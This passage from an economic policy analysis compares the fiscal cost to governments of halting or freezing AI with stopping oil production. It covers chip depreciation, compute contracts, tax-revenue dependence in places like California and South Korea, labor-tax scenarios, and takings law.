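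The loss of customers and staff is harder to measure. A refinery can switch back to a reopened field fairly easily, because one supplier's crude is fairly similar to another's. A business that has rebuilt its software around a foreign model has less reason to return. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that too little computing capacity could send customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A halt would leave customers with no capacity at all. Engineers would also look for other work, and an employer could not count on rehiring the same team after two years.

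### Bills that fall due during a stop

A company that cannot sell still owes money, and this affects tax revenue even if the government owes none of the debt. If the company goes bankrupt during a stop, it may not be there to restart and pay tax. If it survives, it will have losses that most tax systems let it deduct from later profits, so corporate tax revenue could stay low for some time after the data centers reopen.

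These debts are growing. Large technology companies used to pay for most of their data centers out of earnings, but the cost is now so high that they increasingly borrow. Aldasoro and colleagues find that private credit funds, which lend to companies directly rather than through banks or bond markets, have increased their outstanding loans to AI-related companies from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. The average loan lasts 4.7 years, so a two-year halt would take up more than 40 percent of its term. Just under half the loans are secured, and some investors already doubt the long-term value of data centers used as collateral. If one country halted AI alone, its data centers would keep losing value while interest on the loans accumulated.

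Other debt is harder to see. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes "shadow borrowing", in which a separate legal entity borrows to build AI infrastructure and the technology company keeps most of the obligation off its own accounts. A halt could leave that entity unable to renew its loans, or lead its lenders to call on guarantees. Quartz (2026) reports a BIS warning that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once. Selling chips to raise cash would also be difficult. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

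Long contracts for computing may be an even greater burden than loans. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion. About a week later, the company raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

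At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If a halt had begun the next day and the company had to keep paying for computing with no revenue, the first year would have used almost half of that money. Payments after that average about $117 billion a year through 2030, so the rest would have lasted roughly another eight months. This estimate leaves out salaries and other costs, which would shorten the time, and any money from the company's planned share sale, which would lengthen it.

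Anthropic might not have to pay everything it has promised if a government halted AI. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions, such as a supplier obtaining financing or regulatory approval, or comes from agreements that can be terminated. A halt could easily prevent suppliers from meeting those conditions. But these agreements account for only about $4.3 billion of the payments due in the first year. Anthropic has also promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon whether or not it uses the computing, with some exceptions. If a government ban counted as an exception, the suppliers would bear the loss, because they would have bought chips that nobody was paying for.

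Oil producers have debts too, and some must pay for pipeline space they don't use. But a producer with a closed field can still offer lenders the oil in the ground as collateral, while idle chips lose value as collateral each month. An AI company is therefore more likely to fail during a temporary halt, and the halt is more likely to do lasting damage to public revenue.

### A two-year stop in numbers

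In an illustrative example that combines these differences, oil and AI each pay the treasury 10 a year, and the government stops both for two years. The interest rate is 5 percent. Oil output falls by 8 percent a year while the field is producing, and the net price of oil grows by 2 percent a year. Income from existing AI equipment falls by 30 percent a year whether or not the equipment runs.

These rates are continuous, which simplifies the formulas. A continuous fall of 30 percent a year amounts to a drop of about 26 percent over a full year, close to the A100's record on eBay. In the table, *R* is the starting income of 10, *r* is the interest rate, *d* is the decline in oil output, *g* is the growth in oil's price, *a* is the fall in AI income, *T* is the length of the stop (two years) and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

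| | Oil | AI, one country stops | AI, the whole world stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present value without a stop | *R* ÷ (*r* + *d* − *g*) = 90.9 | *R* ÷ (*r* + *a*) = 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Cash cost | *R* × (1 − *e*^(−(*d* − *g*)*T*)) ÷ (*d* − *g*) = 18.8 | *R* × (1 − *e*^(−*aT*)) ÷ *a* = 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Wealth cost | 90.9 × (1 − *e*^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*)) = 5.3 | 28.6 × (1 − *e*^(−(*r* + *a*)*T*)) = 14.4 | 28.6 × (1 − *e*^(−*rT*)) = 2.7 |

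Stopping oil production delays all of the field's income by two years. The treasury loses 5 percent a year in interest and gains 2 percent a year from the higher price, so the field loses about 6 percent of its value. For every 10 of cash the treasury goes without, it loses about 2.8 of wealth and gets the rest back later.

If one country idles its AI equipment for two years, the equipment earns 5.5 a year when it restarts instead of 10. It would have earned 5.5 by then even if it had kept running, so the revenue from the two idle years is never recovered. The loss of wealth is smaller than the loss of cash only because some of the missing money would have arrived later and was therefore worth less from the start.

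The oil figure depends on some generous assumptions. If the price rose by 5 percent a year, Hotelling's rule would hold and the wealth cost would be zero. If it rose by 2 percent but all the postponed barrels could come out on the day of reopening, the cost would be about 0.5, so most of the 5.3 comes from the pressure limit. A field that permanently lost 5 percent of its output to damage would lose another 4.3 of value. If the price fell by 3 percent a year, the field would be worth only 62.5 before the stop. The stop would then cost 9.2 without damage or 11.9 with it, which leaves an oil state with damaged wells and a shrinking market not much better off than a state that taxes AI.

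An AI halt could cost more if chips stayed useful for longer. If income from existing equipment fell by only 10 percent a year, a two-year halt in one country would cost 17.3 in wealth, compared with 14.4 in the main example, because the equipment would have earned more during those two years. Even if CoreWeave and Ornn are right about old chips, the treasury would still lose income for every hour the chips were off, though its income after the restart would be higher.

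The example counts only existing equipment. Without the halt, owners might have kept replacing their chips, and the treasury would then have received 10 a year indefinitely. If investment resumed and income returned to 10 as soon as the halt ended, the government would lose two full years of revenue, worth 19.0 today. If the halt permanently deterred investors, the government would lose far more.

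The result is very different if the whole world stops and no better chips or models appear in the meantime. Existing equipment then reopens earning 10 a year, and the treasury has lost only the interest on waiting, which is 2.7. That is about half the wealth cost of stopping oil, although it is a larger share of a less valuable asset. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* supports this reasoning, because it finds that models lose value when rivals release new ones. But the stop would have to cover the design of chips and models as well as their use. If laboratories kept developing better models without selling them, existing models would become obsolete all at once on the day of reopening. Even a worldwide stop would not cancel loans and computing contracts.

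A state that cannot borrow must cut spending or find other revenue to cover the full cash cost, which over the two years is 18.8 if it stops oil and 15.0 if it stops AI. The cash cost of oil is higher because AI income would have shrunk faster anyway. Expensive borrowing also reduces oil's advantage. At an interest rate of 15 percent, the wealth cost of stopping oil rises to 10.9, while that of stopping AI alone falls slightly, to 13.2. A government therefore benefits most from oil keeping its value if it has savings or can borrow cheaply.

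### Announcing a stop in advance

The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn has argued that when a government gives several years' notice of limits on fossil fuels, the policy can backfire. An owner who expects climate policy to reduce the value of oil later has a reason to sell it now. In the earlier example, an owner who expected a net price of $30 next year instead of $42 would gain by selling today at any price above $28.57. A policy meant to keep oil in the ground can bring some of it out sooner, which Sinn called the green paradox.

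Well pressure weakens the paradox that announcing a future ban can raise oil production before it takes effect. Most wells already produce as fast as their pressure allows, so much of the extra oil would have to come from new wells, which take years to repay their cost. Announcing a ban two years ahead might therefore reduce drilling. A more distant ban leaves time to drill and recover the money, and a country that has been holding wells below their capacity can raise output immediately. In either of these cases, the treasury would collect more before the ban than it had planned, though perhaps at lower oil prices.

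The owner of a data center cannot sell next year's computing this year, so an announced halt would mostly affect whether investors build new data centers. The data center in the first example of quasi-rent costs $100 million and earns $30 million a year above its running costs for five years. To an investor who requires a 10 percent return, all five years of income are worth about $114 million, but the first four are worth only $95 million. That investor would not build it if the government was going to close it within four years of opening. Investors would therefore stop building well before the halt and run their existing data centers until the last day. Real chips earn more of their money early, as Zeoli notes, so construction might continue until somewhat closer to the halt.

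Halting AI could raise tax revenue at first, because companies would have less new equipment to deduct from their profits. Revenue would then fall as the old chips aged. Existing contracts complicate this, because a company like Anthropic has already promised to pay for computing far into the future. It would probably try to leave its conditional agreements first.

An announced freeze could produce something closer to the green paradox. If the government lets developers keep running models already in service, they have a reason to finish training their best model before the deadline. Development would then speed up just before the freeze took effect. This is a guess based on incentives, and a government could weaken the effect by allowing only the models in service on the day of the announcement.

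### How a freeze differs from a halt

Under a freeze, existing models stay on sale, so companies lose much less revenue than under a halt, and they can save a lot on development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 did not bring in enough during its four months as a current product to cover the company's research and development spending in the four months before its launch. If that is typical, the cost of developing the next model keeps these companies from making a profit.

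*AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, attributes the companies' losses to the rapid growth in their computing. Suppose serving customers costs half of what they pay. A company could then use half its chips to serve them and earn enough to pay for the other half, which it would use for research. According to the essay, revenue no longer covers the spending when the company needs three times as much computing next year and wants to do research on that larger scale this year. A freeze would remove most of the reason for such growth.

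A freeze on AI development could increase corporate tax revenue in the short run. Suppose a company has $100 in revenue and spends $50 on serving customers and $60 on development, so it loses $10. If a freeze ends the development spending, the company makes a profit of $50. At the US federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, its tax rises from nothing to about $10, before deductions for earlier losses. However, taxes on share gains might fall if investors had been paying for future growth.

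The savings would come slowly, because companies have already committed to pay for much of the computing they would use for research. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that many of Anthropic's contracts start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years. Short-term contracts would be the easiest to drop and are also the most expensive. According to Nolan, Anthropic blamed them for most of its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. The company could use its remaining research chips to serve customers, but if every developer did the same, the price of computing would fall.

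How long the higher profits lasted would depend on rivals. If developers abroad kept improving their models, customers would gradually switch to them. If revenue and serving costs both fell at the 30 percent rate from the worked example, the company's $50 profit would shrink to about $27 after two years. That is still better than the loss it made before the freeze, but the company would have no new model to replace the lost income.

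A worldwide freeze would keep competitors from releasing better models, but developers with similar products and spare chips would still compete on price. They already do so to some extent. Nolan reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Part of the money saved on development would therefore go to customers through lower prices, and the government would have to collect it from them.

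The treasury would also lose tax revenue from rapid building. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that data centers and chip factories added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to US economic growth over about three years. After earlier investment booms ended, growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. A freeze that raised AI companies' profits could still reduce total tax revenue for a year or two if taxes from builders and equipment makers fell by more than taxes from AI developers rose.

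## How much public revenue depends on AI

Real governments collect very different amounts from oil and from AI, unlike the treasury in the two-year example, which received 10 a year from each. Saudi Arabia's finance ministry recorded about 757 billion riyals of oil revenue in 2024, roughly 60 percent of government revenue. In Iraq and Kuwait the share is closer to 90 percent. Norway also collects a great deal from petroleum, but it pays the net proceeds into a savings fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year. Its budget therefore depends more on the fund's investments than on current petroleum output.

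Budgets have no separate line for AI revenue, so most of the evidence comes from forecasts in which officials attribute unexpected revenue to AI.

### What American states collect

California shows the largest effect. Marsden (2026), in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*, reports that continued strength in AI-driven capital gains raised the state's forecast of tax revenue for its General Fund, the main operating account, by $53 billion over three budget years. That figure comes from Republican fiscal staff in the state senate. The California Budget & Policy Center counts $42.3 billion of additional revenue in the governor's January 2026 proposal, and the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* puts tax revenue in the final budget another $18 billion higher. These two amounts add up to about $60 billion rather than $53 billion, probably because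 the figures don't all cover the same revenues.

*The 2026-27 Budget* (2026), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the California legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, puts the state's revenue from income, sales and corporation taxes at about $658 billion over the same three years. The $53 billion windfall is about 8 percent of that total, but it measures only how much revenue exceeded an earlier forecast. That forecast already included some AI revenue, which would make AI's true share higher, and some of the excess came from companies that have little to do with AI, which would make it lower.

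Marsden lists a $5.7 billion budget balance for Minnesota for fiscal years 2028 and 2029, but this figure does not measure AI revenue, and $5 billion of it is left over from the current budget period. Session Daily's *State budget forecast projects $5.7 billion surplus, warns of future shortfall* (2026) reports that the state's February forecast had projected a balance of only $377 million, so the outlook improved by about $5.3 billion. Officials attributed the stronger economy largely to AI-related business investment, so AI accounts for some unknown part of the improvement. New York raised its tax forecast for the current year by $8.1 billion, with much of the gain coming from income tax and a booming financial sector. AI is one cause of Wall Street's profits, along with mergers and heavy trading.

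Taxes aimed at data centers bring in much less. Since July 2026, Virginia has charged data center operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The first $600 million a year goes to the state's general fund, and the rest goes into a fund for refunds to the operators. The tax raises $600 million when data centers use about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A cap on AI that left their use above that level would reduce the refunds but not the general fund's revenue from this tax. North Carolina ended a sales tax exemption for data centers' electricity and expects $21.4 million from the change in fiscal 2027. Both measures also cover data centers that do no AI work.

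### Revenue that depends on share prices

Much of California's windfall depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so a halt could remove it before any data center closed. Technology companies pay many employees partly in shares, which California taxes as wages at their price when the employee receives them. An employee who receives 100 shares at $200 has $20,000 of taxable pay. If news of a coming halt cuts the price to $100, the next 100 shares add only $10,000, even though the company is operating as before. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimates that stock pay at the state's technology companies accounts for about 10 percent of the income tax that employers withhold from pay, or roughly $10 billion a year. Those companies include Apple, whose share price depends on many things besides AI.

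Revenue from capital gains tax is even more sensitive to share prices. If a share bought at $150 falls from $200 to $140, a 30 percent drop in price eliminates the whole taxable gain. Investors who sell at a loss can also deduct that loss from later gains, which keeps revenue low for a while after the market recovers.

Oil revenue is volatile too, but when a large exporter cuts production, the price of its remaining oil tends to rise. News of an AI halt, by contrast, would push AI share prices down. The treasury would still keep the tax it had collected on earlier gains, much as it keeps an upfront payment for drilling rights.

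Estimates for a stock market crash give the closest indication of how much revenue could be lost. *The 2027-28 Budget* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) includes a scenario in which share prices peak at the end of 2026 and collapse during 2027. The office estimates that this would produce an annual deficit of $35 billion by the 2028–29 fiscal year, compared with $15 billion in its main forecast (Yu, *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, 2026). The crash would add about $20 billion a year to the deficit, close to 9 percent of General Fund revenue in the current budget. Revenue would fall by more than that from today's level, because the main forecast already allows for some weakness in the market. In May 2026, the office warned that a repeat of the dot-com bust could create a $100 billion revenue shortfall.

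California would struggle to wait for lost revenue to return, because its constitution requires a balanced budget for the coming year and the enacted budget leaves less than $20 billion in reserves. Yu reports the Legislative Analyst's view that closing even a $15 billion gap would mean undoing essentially every expansion of services since 2019–20, or passing a new tax bigger than the state's existing extra tax on top earners. A halt would probably cost more than a crash, because after a crash AI companies can still sell their products, pay their staff and pay tax.

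The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the boom looks like a speculative bubble. If it is going to burst anyway, the state would soon lose the revenue even without a halt, so the fiscal cost of a halt would be smaller than the fall in revenue that followed it. Politicians would find it hard to explain this to voters, who would see the halt and the deficit arrive together.

### A county and a chip-making country

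A few places depend on AI much more than California does. Virginia's legislative audit commission found in 2024 that data centers supplied almost a third of local revenue in Loudoun County, outside Washington. Most of this money comes from a property tax on the computers in the data centers. Owners owe the tax whether or not the computers are running, so a halt would not stop the revenue at once.

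The revenue would still fall fairly fast. Suppose a county taxes computers at 4 percent of their assessed value. It assesses them at 50 percent of the purchase price in their first year, 40 percent in the second, and so on down to 10 percent from the fifth year onward. Owners buy $20 million of equipment every year and keep it for five years, which brings the county $1.2 million a year. If a halt stops new purchases and the owners leave the old machines in place, revenue from the tax drops to $880,000 after one year and $640,000 after two, a loss of almost half. Letting owners keep installing equipment during a halt would prevent this only if they kept buying it, and few would buy machines they could not use.

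South Korea gives an idea of how much tax revenue a government can lose when its chip industry stops making money. Memory chip prices had collapsed by 2023, and Samsung Electronics, the country's largest company, made an operating loss that year, not counting its subsidiaries. It paid no corporate tax for 2023. The government's corporate tax revenue fell 22 percent, from 80.4 trillion won in 2023 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. Other companies also had bad years, so Samsung and its chips explain only part of the drop. The drop equaled about 5 percent of all national tax revenue, which is serious but far less than Saudi Arabia would lose without oil.

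The Korean slump came from an ordinary glut of chips. AI data centers now buy a lot of Korean memory chips, so a halt to AI in the United States could cause another slump. A chip-making country can therefore lose its AI revenue because of a foreign government's decision. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, faces the same risk.

### Tax breaks and what a halt would save

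AI is currently reducing revenue from one of the main US federal taxes, the corporate income tax. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) reports that corporate tax payments are down 25 percent, or $96 billion, after falling 15 percent the year before. Companies are reporting their best profits in years, but the 2025 tax law lets them deduct equipment costs immediately instead of over many years. Microsoft told investors that its current tax bill had dropped from $14.1 billion to $2.5 billion.

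AI spending is large enough to explain a fall of this size. Goldman Sachs expects it to approach $600 billion in the United States this year. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of data center spending. If the same share applies here, deducting the equipment's full cost immediately at the 21 percent federal rate would save companies up to $95 billion in tax this year. The actual saving would be smaller because companies could have deducted part of the cost under the old rules, and some don't have enough profit to use the whole deduction. Faler also mentions causes unrelated to AI. Many companies finished paying a one-time tax on overseas profits last year, and the government collected and then refunded some tariffs. Companies don't explain their quarterly payments in enough detail to separate these causes.

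A halt might save the treasury money in its first year, but an immediate deduction mostly changes when a company pays tax. Suppose a company buys chips for $100, which cuts its tax by $21 right away, and then earns $130 from them over several years. It has nothing left to deduct, so it owes $27.30 in tax on those earnings. A government that halts AI before the purchase keeps the $21 but gives up the $27.30 later. If it halts AI just after the purchase, it loses both. The 2025 law therefore makes it cheaper for the government to prevent the next round of data centers and more expensive to shut down the ones companies have just built.

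Halting AI would not necessarily recover the revenue that states forgo through tax breaks. Marsden cites estimates that Wisconsin may forgo $1.5 billion in sales tax between 2024 and 2028 by exempting data center operators. If a halt meant that nobody bought the servers, there would be no sale to tax, and Wisconsin would gain only if the builders' money went instead to something it does tax. Tax credits are closer to spending, because a company can use them to reduce what it owes on other business. New Jersey has halved a planned $500 million program of credits for AI and data center projects. A halt before companies had earned the remaining credits would save the state whatever they would otherwise have claimed.

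### What returns when people take the work back

Oil exporters' budgets list oil revenue separately, which gives the finance ministry a starting figure for how much the government depends on oil. The figure understates that dependence, because builders and shopkeepers in those countries pay their taxes out of money that the government first earned from oil. AI can affect every tax in the budget at once, increasing some revenues and reducing others, so a halt would also raise some and lower others.

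Tax on labor is the largest source of revenue that a government could recover by halting AI. Wenger (2026) estimates that it provides about two-thirds of US federal revenue in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a brief from the American research organization RAND. Price and Suresh, also at RAND, give a figure of 84 percent for 2024, but they count payroll taxes and all individual income tax, including tax on dividends and capital gains. Two-thirds is therefore the better figure for labor alone.

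Over the next 15 years, AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work, according to Wenger. If workers paid an average amount of tax on those hours, losing them would reduce federal revenue by 7 to 10 percent, not counting any revenue from AI. The reduction could be larger because Wenger expects lawyers, software developers and financial professionals to be among the hardest hit, and they pay tax at higher rates than most people.

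In RAND's analysis, how much of this the treasury gets back through other taxes depends on whether the displaced workers find other jobs and whether AI companies can charge monopoly prices or have to sell at close to cost. RAND used the four resulting scenarios to study how AI affects revenue, and the consequences of a halt can be worked out from the same reasoning.

| Scenario | What happens to revenue | What a halt would do |
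|---|---|---|
| Workers find new jobs, AI is expensive | A shock at first, then wages and AI profits both pay tax | Removes the tax on AI profits and forces many people to change jobs again |
| Workers find new jobs, AI is cheap | Wages keep paying tax, while AI and the firms it undercuts earn little profit | Removes little direct tax but raises prices |
| Workers don't find jobs, AI is expensive | Profits replace wages and pay about half as much tax | Raises revenue if more than about half the lost work returns to people |
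| Workers don't find jobs, AI is cheap | Tax on wages and tax on profits both shrink | Raises revenue if even a small part of the work returns |

The "half" in the third scenario comes from Price and Suresh, who find that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. The earlier example has the same ratio, with the treasury collecting 15 percent on AI's work and 30 percent on wages for the same work.

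The fourth scenario is the worst for the budget. Price and Suresh describe how cheap AI could replace or undercut many firms, so that the goods and services those firms used to sell bring in little or no profit. Prices and corporate income tax revenue would fall, and people who had lost their jobs would pay little tax of any kind. A government would have the least revenue to lose by halting AI in this scenario, and it would have a budgetary reason to do so because AI had reduced its revenue. A halt would cost more to a government that had found a way to tax AI well.

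A government that halted AI might also save on support for people out of work. Gimbel, of the Budget Lab at Yale, warns that anyone counting on AI to reduce the national debt must include the cost of supporting the workers it displaces (Fortune, 2026). That spending would fall after a halt if those workers were rehired. But support for people who lose their jobs because of the halt would rise, and for the first year or two they might well outnumber the rehired workers. Price and Suresh estimate that even if workers displaced by AI look for new jobs and find similar pay, the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession. Moving those workers back after a halt could cause another such shock.

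### How far labor's share would have to fall

ITIF objects that revenue from labor is much more secure than this debate implies. Its model starts with labor's 57 percent share of US income in 2023 and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion. Ordinary economic growth would raise revenue to about $4.9 trillion the next year. For revenue to fall below its starting level instead, labor's share would have to drop to about 52 percent that year. Because growth continues, the share would have to fall to about 47 percent in the second year and 21 percent by the tenth to keep revenue below that level. Over the past 73 years, labor's share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year.

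If anything, the calculation understates ITIF's case. It removes the tax on lost wages but adds no extra tax on the profits that replace them. It also keeps growth at its historical average, although AI that could take over so much work would presumably make the economy grow faster.

A drop this fast is now conceivable, but even in an extreme scenario, ITIF would probably be right that federal revenue keeps rising. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models one such scenario, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. Labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year. Extending ITIF's method to four years suggests that labor's share would have to fall by about 16 points to bring revenue below its starting level, slightly more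 than the 15 points in this scenario.

But a government may still be unable to pay its bills when revenue rises, because pensions, wages and medical costs rise too. At the 17 percent tax rate on labor in ITIF's model, a 15-percentage-point fall in labor's share of income would cost the treasury about 2.6 percent of GDP, or around a seventh of usual federal revenue. Taxes on the extra profits would recover some of that.

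The cost of a halt to a government is the difference between its revenue with AI and its revenue without it. ITIF's test also uses the wrong comparison for this decision, because it compares revenue with AI to the previous year's revenue. If AI makes the economy grow by 15 percent a year, revenue can rise every year, as ITIF expects, and so can the government's dependence on AI.

### From today's economy to one where AI does most of the work

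Korinek and Lockwood would move the main tax from labor to consumption as wages shrink, but they don't expect that to work forever. In a later stage, autonomous AI systems produce most of the economy's value and use more and more of it themselves, for example to build more AI. People then consume only a small part of output, so taxing their spending no longer raises enough, and the government has to tax the AI systems directly.

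Korinek and Lockwood treat that last tax as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. Whatever the government takes this year cannot be reinvested, so next year's stock is smaller than it would have been. The best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future. Suppose AI capital is worth 100 and grows by 10 percent a year before tax. A patient government that takes 3 percent of the stock each year would collect about 23 a year after 30 years. An impatient government that takes 8 percent would collect about 14. The patient government has managed its AI revenue better, but it would also lose more each year if it then had to halt AI.

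The following example gives rough numbers for the whole progression. Before AI, the economy produces 100, of which labor earns 60 and capital earns 40. The government collects 24 by taxing labor income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. The first row of the table assumes that AI has added 3 percent to output, a rough guess at today's economy. The second row sets output at 140 and takes labor's share from the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues. In the third row, AI does most of the work and output has tripled.

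| Economy | Output | Labor's share | Revenue | Revenue lost if output returns to 100 | Revenue lost if people are slow to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is one industry among many | 103 | 59% | 24.6 | 2% | 7% |
| AI does much of the cognitive work | 140 | 45% | 30.5 | 21% | 29% |
| AI does most work | 300 | 10% | 49.5 | 52% | 66% |

The second-to-last column assumes that people take back all their old work at once and labor again earns 60 percent of income. In the last column, output falls below 100 after the halt, to 95 in the first economy, 90 in the second and 70 in the third. The fall is deepest where people have been away from the work longest. In the extreme scenario, many of the unemployed would have lost their jobs only a year or two earlier and employers could probably rehire them, but after a generation much of the skill would be gone.

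These percentages come from assumed numbers, but the pattern would hold even if those numbers changed by a fairly large amount. In the first economy, a halt costs the treasury less than a bad recession might. That economy resembles the United States as a whole more than it resembles California or Loudoun County. In the third economy, the loss is similar to what Saudi Arabia would lose without its oil revenue, even though the government never introduced a special tax on AI and its revenue has fallen from 24 to 16.5 percent of output.

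A government in the third economy would probably want to collect 24 percent of output again. It could do so by raising the tax on capital income from 15 to about 23 percent, which would bring revenue to 72. If it then halted AI and people took back all their old work, revenue would fall to about 27, a loss of 62 percent, compared with 52 percent at the old tax rates.

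## Who owns the asset and who bears the loss

Saudi Arabia would lose most of its revenue without oil because the state owns the oil and nearly all of the company that pumps it. A government that only taxes an industry loses less when the industry stops, because private owners bear the rest of the loss. But those owners can sue, and if they win, the government pays for part of their loss as well as its own.

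### Who owns oil and who owns computing power

State companies control close to 60 percent of the world's oil and gas reserves and accounted for half of production in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's *Advancing Methane Emissions Reductions by National Oil Companies*. In the Middle East, they account for about 85 percent of production. Saudi Aramco and the National Iranian Oil Company together produce roughly as much as the seven big international companies known as the majors. Governments own even more of the world's oil than these figures indicate, because a private company licensed to produce oil usually doesn't own it while it is still in the ground.

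Ownership also brings debts. Mexico's state oil company, Pemex, owes more than $100 billion and has needed government money several times in the past decade. If Mexico stopped producing oil, its government would lose the income and would probably also have to deal with Pemex's lenders.

The United States is the main exception. Its early land and mining laws let minerals pass to private owners along with the land, according to the US Department of the Interior. The federal government owns 61 percent of the country's mineral rights, onshore and offshore, but only 25 percent of American oil comes from federal property, according to a US House of Representatives (2025) committee memo. Onshore federal land supplied 14 percent in fiscal 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Royalties on oil from non-federal property go to a state, a tribe or a private landowner.

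AI computing power is owned very differently from oil. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter, while Chinese companies have just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. In a separate Epoch AI dataset, the private sector's share of AI computing capacity doubled from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. These are estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' figures, and Epoch can't assign a sizable remainder to any particular owner.

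The best-known AI developers own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, nearly all of it rented. A halt would therefore hurt both the developer and the chips' owner, and the developer, the owner and the data center may be in three different countries. Epoch's figures cover who owns the chips, not where they are, so a finance ministry can't use them to work out how much of the loss would fall within its borders.

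### Where 100 of lost income falls

The table assumes that a stop costs an industry 100 of net income in a year, before taxes, royalties and other payments to governments. The IMF's *Fiscal Analysis of Resource Industries* measures government take with an average effective tax rate, which covers everything a project pays the state over its life. In 2012, IMF staff put the typical rate at 65 to 85 percent for petroleum and 45 to 65 percent for mining. The table uses 75 percent for a private oil company. The AI cases use the 21 percent US corporate tax rate and assume that the domestic company spends 60 on new chips and deducts it all at once.

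| Who would have earned the 100 | What the treasury loses | What others lose |
|---|---|---|
| State oil company | 100 | Nothing |
| Private oil company | 75 | 25, borne by its owners |
| Domestic AI company | 8.4 | 91.6, borne by its owners |
| Foreign AI company, no special tax | 0 | 100, borne by its owners and its home treasury |
| Foreign AI company, 2 percent tax on revenue | 6.7 | 93.3, borne by its owners and its home treasury |

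If a production cut costs the state oil company 100, its contribution to the budget might fall by less than 100 at first. For example, if the company would have kept 30 of that to drill new wells, the budget loses 70 this year and the state loses the other 30 because the company it owns is worth less.

The domestic AI company pays tax on only 40 of its income this year, but a halt would also cost the treasury future tax on the new chips' earnings.

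A government collects almost no corporate tax from a foreign AI company, as Wossnig's simulation assumes. Britain would collect more if it extended its digital services tax, which is 2 percent of revenue, to AI. At a 30 percent margin, a company with 100 of net income has 333 of revenue, so the tax would raise 6.7. A government that halted AI would also lose sales tax on AI subscriptions, though customers would spend some of the money they saved on other things it taxes. The company's home government would lose corporate tax because of a decision made abroad.

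The government's share of oil income depends heavily on who owns the oil, as American wells on private land show. Suppose a well has revenue of 150 and costs of 50, leaving 100 before royalties and taxes. A landowner who charges a 20 percent royalty receives 30, and a 5 percent state production tax takes 7.5. The company has 62.5 left and pays 13.1 in federal corporate tax, while the landowner pays perhaps 7.5 in income tax. Governments therefore collect about 28 of the 100, which is much closer to what they would get from an AI company than to what Saudi Arabia gets from Aramco. If the federal government owned the land and charged a 12.5 percent royalty, its onshore rate for decades according to Hanna's (2025) testimony to Congress, the public share would be about 42.

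Halting AI would therefore cost a government little in lost tax revenue. But the private owners in the last three rows would lose more than nine tenths of the income, and they would have a strong reason to try to recover it from the government.

### When owners can demand compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A government nearly always has to pay when it seizes property, but usually doesn't when it only forbids a particular use. In most disputes over regulation, courts apply the test the Supreme Court set out in *Penn Central* in 1978, which weighs how much the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and what kind of action the government took.

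A stricter rule applies to land. If a regulation leaves land with no economic value, the government generally owes compensation unless existing law prohibited the use. But in the 1992 case that established this rule, *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council*, the court suggested that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new regulations might make their property worthless. Chips are movable equipment and account for most of a data center's cost, so most of the investment has the weaker protection.

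Older cases also favor the government. Kansas banned the making of alcohol, and in 1887 the Supreme Court refused to compensate a brewer whose buildings had lost most of their value. During the Second World War, federal officials closed gold mines to free miners and equipment for more useful work, and in 1958 the court held that the owners had no right to compensation. In 2002 it ruled that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An owner seeking compensation for a two-year halt to AI would have to show why these rulings didn't apply, and the claim would look even weaker if the government was responding to a serious danger. The government's position would be much weaker if it took over the idle chips for its own use.

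xAI has already tried the takings argument on a much smaller matter, claiming that a California law took its trade secrets by requiring it to disclose information about its training data. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused in March to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that the disclosures threatened any secret, and that the company has appealed. There seems to be no published legal analysis of whether a government would owe compensation for a general halt to AI.

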